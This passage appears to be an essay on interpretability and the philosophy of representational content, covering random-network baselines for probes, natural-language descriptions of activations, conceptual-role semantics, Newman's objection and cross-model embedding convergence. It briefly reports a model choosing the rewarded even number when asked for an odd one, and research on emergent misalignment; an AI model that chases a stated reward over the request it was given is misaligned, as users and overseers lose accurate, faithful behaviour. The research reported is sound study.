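In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested so many points in the scan that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and proposes a simple test. Researchers apply the same method to many random versions of a network and count how many give a result at least as good as the real one:

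p = (1 + number of random networks that do as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe. For the first two, the researchers used BERT, an older language model from Google:

- *Whether a film review is positive:* probes beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on random networks.
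- *Parts of speech:* only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- *The location of named places:* in a small Pythia model, the word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones.

BERT's other layers may still contain information about parts of speech despite these results. Much of that information is already in the word vectors and remains after they pass through random layers, so a probe can correctly detect it in the activations even though the network has done nothing to compute it. A claim that a network has *learned* to represent something should rest on how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one.

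The location result is encouraging for defenders of labels because it passes this stricter comparison. Labels can pass a similar one. When Vetter and colleagues chose features by their descriptions, those features made models misaligned far more often than random features from the same pool did. This is better evidence than a high score because it tests what the features do and compares them with a baseline.

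### Describing activations in sentences

A label of a few words can't express much, so some researchers train language models to describe activations in full sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system at Anthropic. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs, and another, the reconstructor, tries to turn the paragraphs back into the vector. Both first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at that point in a text. They then train together to improve the reconstruction:

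score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average vector)

For three Claude models, the score reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions must therefore contain a lot of information about the activations, but they can do this without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description with two parts. The first is that a state is active on words like "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, the second could be false without lowering the score.

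An experiment in the post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports them. The researchers asked Claude to make its initial summaries false, then trained a verbaliser for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on the results. A judge found 99.3% of this verbaliser's claims implausible, yet it reached a reconstruction score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. The false summaries still tended to quote the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of the score. A verbaliser trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, scored 0.67.

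Only 21% of even the ordinary verbaliser's claims were plausible, and training reduced that share to 7.6%. Anthropic's verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 did better. According to the same post, its claims were accurate 64% of the time when they concerned the theme of a text, 28% when they named a person or thing, and 24% when they gave a detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting claims that recur over several words. They caution that their accuracy figures cover only claims about the text. Claims about the model's own thinking, which people want most, are harder to check.

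One way to check such descriptions is to investigate what they suggest using other methods. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples.

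Another way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to related words. They then ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. Some of this effect may have come from simply making the word "mouse" more likely.

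In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added tests with known answers. They asked the model Qwen3-8B when a book was written, how old a blogger was, and what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions can bring out information that the model encodes but doesn't output when asked directly. Rewarding true claims in a short final stage of training also made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague.

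The verbalisers did less well at explaining why the model answered as it did. In one test, a black square marked the right answer in thirty questions and a wrong answer in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to tell from the verbaliser's description whether Qwen would have answered differently without the square. Neither longer training nor an improved design helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done under different conditions. On Woodward's account, an explanation has to provide that information, so a true description of what a state represents may still not explain the model's behaviour.

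Verbalisers can also describe how extra training has changed a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that verbalisers could identify the purpose of the training before the retrained model had written anything. However, other methods were better at detecting emergent misalignment.

### When several contents fit the evidence

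An experiment on rewards comes closer to the third failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a note saying that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When they edited its descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and changed the activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could instead represent the instructions, or just be a tendency towards a certain output, because all of these would respond to the change the same way.

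They are right that this experiment cannot separate the two possibilities, but another one might. We could make the same change and then ask the model which numbers earn a reward. Its answer should change if we changed its belief about the reward, but not if we changed only its tendency to write even numbers. That two labels fit one experiment equally well does not by itself show that the content is indeterminate.

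Some rival labels would fit the results of every such experiment, as "the faces differ" and "the inputs differ" do in the four-input network. Even if neither Shea's appeal to training history nor Egan's appeal to the purpose of the explanation can decide between them, the content is only partly indeterminate, because both labels exclude "the shapes differ". The evidence from random networks and false descriptions doesn't bear on whether the content is indeterminate, because it concerns inaccurate descriptions and features the network doesn't use.

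### The same tests for structural explanations

Explanations that use circuits or algorithms instead of labels also need random-network controls. Sutter and colleagues found an algorithm in language models with random weights when they used flexible maps, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists circuits and causal abstraction among the methods that can "explain" a random network.

The paper attributes much of the trouble with causal methods to networks that have more than one sufficient route to the same output. Suppose units A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If we remove B by fixing it at 0, the output still always matches the input, so the circuit through A passes the test. The circuit through B passes for the same reason. Each circuit contains a single unit, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. But if the input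 is 0 and we set A alone to 1, the output becomes 1, whereas the circuit through B predicts 0. Setting B alone to 1 rules out the circuit through A in the same way, so the remaining account is that the network uses both units.

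## Whether meaning can be recovered from structure

A network's causal structure may already contain meaning, although the arguments so far are based on the assumption that we either add meaning to that structure or leave it out. If the relations among a network's states determined what each state means, a complete structural account would include the content too, and most of the dispute would disappear.

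### Meaning as a role in a system

*Conceptual-role semantics* is the best-known theory of this kind. As Block (1997) explains in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, it identifies the meaning of a representation with its role in perception, thought and decision-making, including the role it would play in circumstances that never arise. In physics, for example, nobody can define "force", "mass" and "momentum" without using other terms from the same group, so students learn them together by using them to solve problems.

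The theory also works well for logical words, but only if we already know which state counts as acceptance. If accepting both P and Q leads people to accept S, and accepting S leads them to accept both P and Q, then S seems to mean "P and Q". But if we have mistaken rejection for acceptance, the same pattern fits "P or Q", because people reject "P or Q" exactly when they reject both P and Q. A defender of the theory could look at how the states guide action, but that goes beyond the relations among the symbols.

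Wide content is harder to explain this way, because a person on Earth and a duplicate on the planet with XYZ have states with the same internal roles. Some defenders therefore divide meaning into two factors, an internal role that fixes narrow content and an external relation that fixes reference. On this view, a complete account of a network's internal structure would specify its narrow content but not what it refers to. Gilbert Harman instead included causal links to the world in the roles themselves, so the role of "water" includes its links to the liquid in lakes. Block calls these "long-arm" roles.

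In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) use conceptual-role theory to argue that these models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because conceptual roles consist of relations among internal states. *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* makes the stronger claim that syntax is enough for the semantics needed to understand language.

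Fodor objects that manipulating symbols leads only to more symbols. We could follow the word "Napoleon" through every book in a library without reaching Napoleon. Block replies that long-arm roles, which include a symbol's causal relations to things in the world, can connect the word to the man, or that a separate account of reference can explain the connection. That answers Fodor, but it gives up the idea that internal structure is enough to determine meaning.

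Errors also make it hard to derive content from roles, because a state's actual role includes the mistakes it leads to, and a network's structure alone doesn't show which of its outputs are mistakes. Anyone attempting this must say which parts of a role determine content, and Block reports that defenders of the theory don't agree on the answer.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman made a more general case against relying on structure. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman, 1928) defines two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. A drawing of dots and lines can therefore have the same structure as a group of people, some of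 whom know each other, even though being joined by a line is a different relation from being acquainted.

Suppose we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure. Newman pointed out that we would then know almost nothing about the world. In Russell's logical sense, a relation between two things is just a set of pairs, and if there are enough things, we can always choose pairs that produce the structure we want. The claim therefore amounts to a statement about how many things there are.

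Newman argued that excluding arbitrary lists of pairs and allowing only "real" relations doesn't help, because trivial but real relations are easy to find. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, then "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real relation that links a to each of the others. Allowing only "important" relations doesn't help either, because we would have to rank relations knowing only which things they connect. He concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as being close together in space and time.

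Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. On the first, we don't specify the relations, so we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure itself, so we know a good deal about how things are related, but not which things they are.

### Four people in a ring

An example adapted from Newman shows the difference. Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Cara, Cara knows Dev, and Dev knows Ann, but the other two pairs have never met. A map of the group shows four dots in a ring, numbered 1 to 4, without names. There are 24 ways to assign the people to the dots.

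| What we know | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| The lines stand for some relation | 24 |
| The lines stand for acquaintance | 8 |
| Ann is dot 1 | 2 |
| Ann is dot 1 and Ben is dot 2 | 1 |

If the lines can stand for any relation, every assignment of people to dots fits, because we can always define a relation that holds only between the pairs the lines connect. If the lines must stand for acquaintance, we can still put any of the four people at dot 1 and go round the ring in either direction. Because the pattern is symmetrical, we can't work out who is who from it alone, but once we know who is at two neighbouring dots, we can work out the rest.

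The four-input network also has eight symmetries of this kind. We can swap x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄, or the first pair with the second, and if we relabel the hidden units to match, every weight stays the same. Even if we knew that one pair of inputs stood for shapes and the other for faces, we couldn't tell from the structure which was which.

Newman's stronger objection applies to the proposal that a network represents whatever in the world has the same structure, because far too many things have that structure under some relation or other. A large network may have no symmetries, so that it fits a given set of things in only one way, but somebody still has to specify the things and the relation. The objection doesn't make the network's internal structure trivial, because there we know what the relations are: one activation depends on another through known weights.

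### Translating between models without a dictionary

Even so, structure is surprisingly useful in practice. An *embedding model* turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. Two models usually give the same text quite different vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate one model's vectors into the other's without any examples of the same text embedded by both.

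They gave vec2vec the vectors of a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. It converts both sets into a shared space and from there into either model's space. Its training has four aims:

- *Realism:* another network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail.
- *Reconstruction:* a vector should survive conversion into the shared space and back.
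- *Cycle consistency:* a vector should survive translation into the other model's space and back.
- *Preserved relations:* two vectors should be as similar after translation as before.

When the researchers dropped either of the last two aims for one pair of models, accuracy fell to zero.

To measure accuracy, they checked how often the real vector closest to a translation belonged to the right text, usually out of 8,192 texts. Three of the models share a base model, BERT, and their vectors for the same text matched almost perfectly without any translation. The more informative results come from pairs with different base models:

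| Texts | Correct matches (worst to best pair) |
|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets (out of 800) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Passages like those used in training, with one model (CLIP) partly trained on images | 0–72% |

Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. It also required a lot of data. Accuracy was 81% with 50,000 passages from one of the models but only 1% with 10,000.

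The first row is strong evidence that separately trained text models arrange ordinary English in much the same way, and that the arrangement is irregular enough for a program to find the right match. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies a simpler version of the method to different people's brain responses to images. It sorts each person's responses into clusters, matches them by how similar the clusters are to one another, and then looks for the rotation that best aligns one person's responses with the other's.

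Jha and colleagues could also tell what some of the hidden texts were about. With the best pairs of models, they extracted some information from up to 80% of a sample of 50 emails. But they did this by translating the vectors into the space of a model they could use. For example, they could give that model the name of a disease and see which translated medical records were close to the resulting vector. If they had been unable to use either model, they could still have matched the two sets of vectors, but would not have known what any of the texts were about.

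### Whether models converge

Jha and colleagues built on *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, they found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest and the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement.

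Huh and colleagues also argued mathematically that if every event produced exactly one picture and exactly one description, certain learners would arrive at the same pattern of similarities from the pictures as from the descriptions. Real pictures and captions don't match one-to-one, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Later tests have given different results on how much the models share. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher by chance, and corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded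 that models converge on which items are close together, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement between vision and language models about which items are neighbours is coarse. When the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest pictures and a language model's ten nearest captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more items to choose from, a vision model's nearest pictures might show cars in the same pose, while a language model's nearest captions describe the same type of car.

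*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that these studies conflict because some of their tests are stricter than others. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so agreeing on them is harder. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend when applied to the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, agreement about the overall arrangement still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore regard convergence on that arrangement as an open question, which seems right.

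Some of the similarity between models may have little to do with reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), and attributes much of the resemblance to the models' shared design. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

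### What a match leaves open

A match between two models shows that a state in one has the same place in its structure as a state in the other, but not what either state refers to. The twin lake detectors match perfectly, yet one represents water and the other XYZ. Landau and Keren argue that such comparisons can't solve the disjunction problem either. If two models both respond to a badly lit horse as they do to dogs, we can't tell from their agreement whether they are both wrong.

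To say what the states refer to, we need an anchor outside both models, just as somebody had to tell us which dot was Ann. A small anchor may be enough. Huh and colleagues suggest that a language model could have some grounding in vision without training on paired text and images. They compare this with the old question of whether a person born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They answer that the person couldn't at first but would soon learn, and they cite evidence that blind children who gain sight learn this quickly. The comparison suggests that shared structure makes reference easier to establish, but that some experience of how the two sides correspond is still necessary.

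### How a language model's states might refer

Many language models receive only text, so it is unclear what could connect their representations to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and what it represents, as the most fundamental. On their account, for a state to refer, it must carry information about something in the world, and learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The second condition is close to Shea's view that content depends on a task that training has stabilised.

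Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly, because what people write depends partly on what the world is like. Training on human feedback might satisfy the second. Suppose people reward a model for saying that Canberra is the capital of Australia and penalise it for saying Sydney. The weights change partly because of a fact about Australia, and training strengthens states that help the model get that fact right. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that learning to predict text could also satisfy the second condition, though only in limited domains. They don't think a model needs a camera or a robot body to meet these conditions.

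Their account is plausible, but raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. The same training might therefore give a state the function of tracking the raters' opinions about Australia rather than the facts. To tell which it tracks, we would need cases in which the raters were wrong.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a structural correspondence between a model's states and part of the world isn't enough by itself to make those states represent the world, but that it could be if the model's use of the correspondence explained its success at a task. But a model that only reads and writes text seems to have only tasks about text.

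*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. It rejects the replies that a model can borrow meanings by deferring to human speakers and that conceptual roles are enough for meaning. It accepts that people can still gain knowledge from what the models write.

Others think a model's outputs refer, but only because of people. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the reference to the intentions of the model's designers. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from the human text a model learned from. They see a problem for this view when a model makes up a new name for something new, because no earlier text used that name for it.

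These arguments are mostly about a model's words. Coelho Mollo and Millière start instead from its internal states, which they think can have content without a mind or any understanding behind them. A hidden state could therefore refer to Canberra even if nobody is asserting the sentence the model prints. On their account, what the state refers to depends on how training produced it, which we can describe in causal terms but can't infer from the finished weights.
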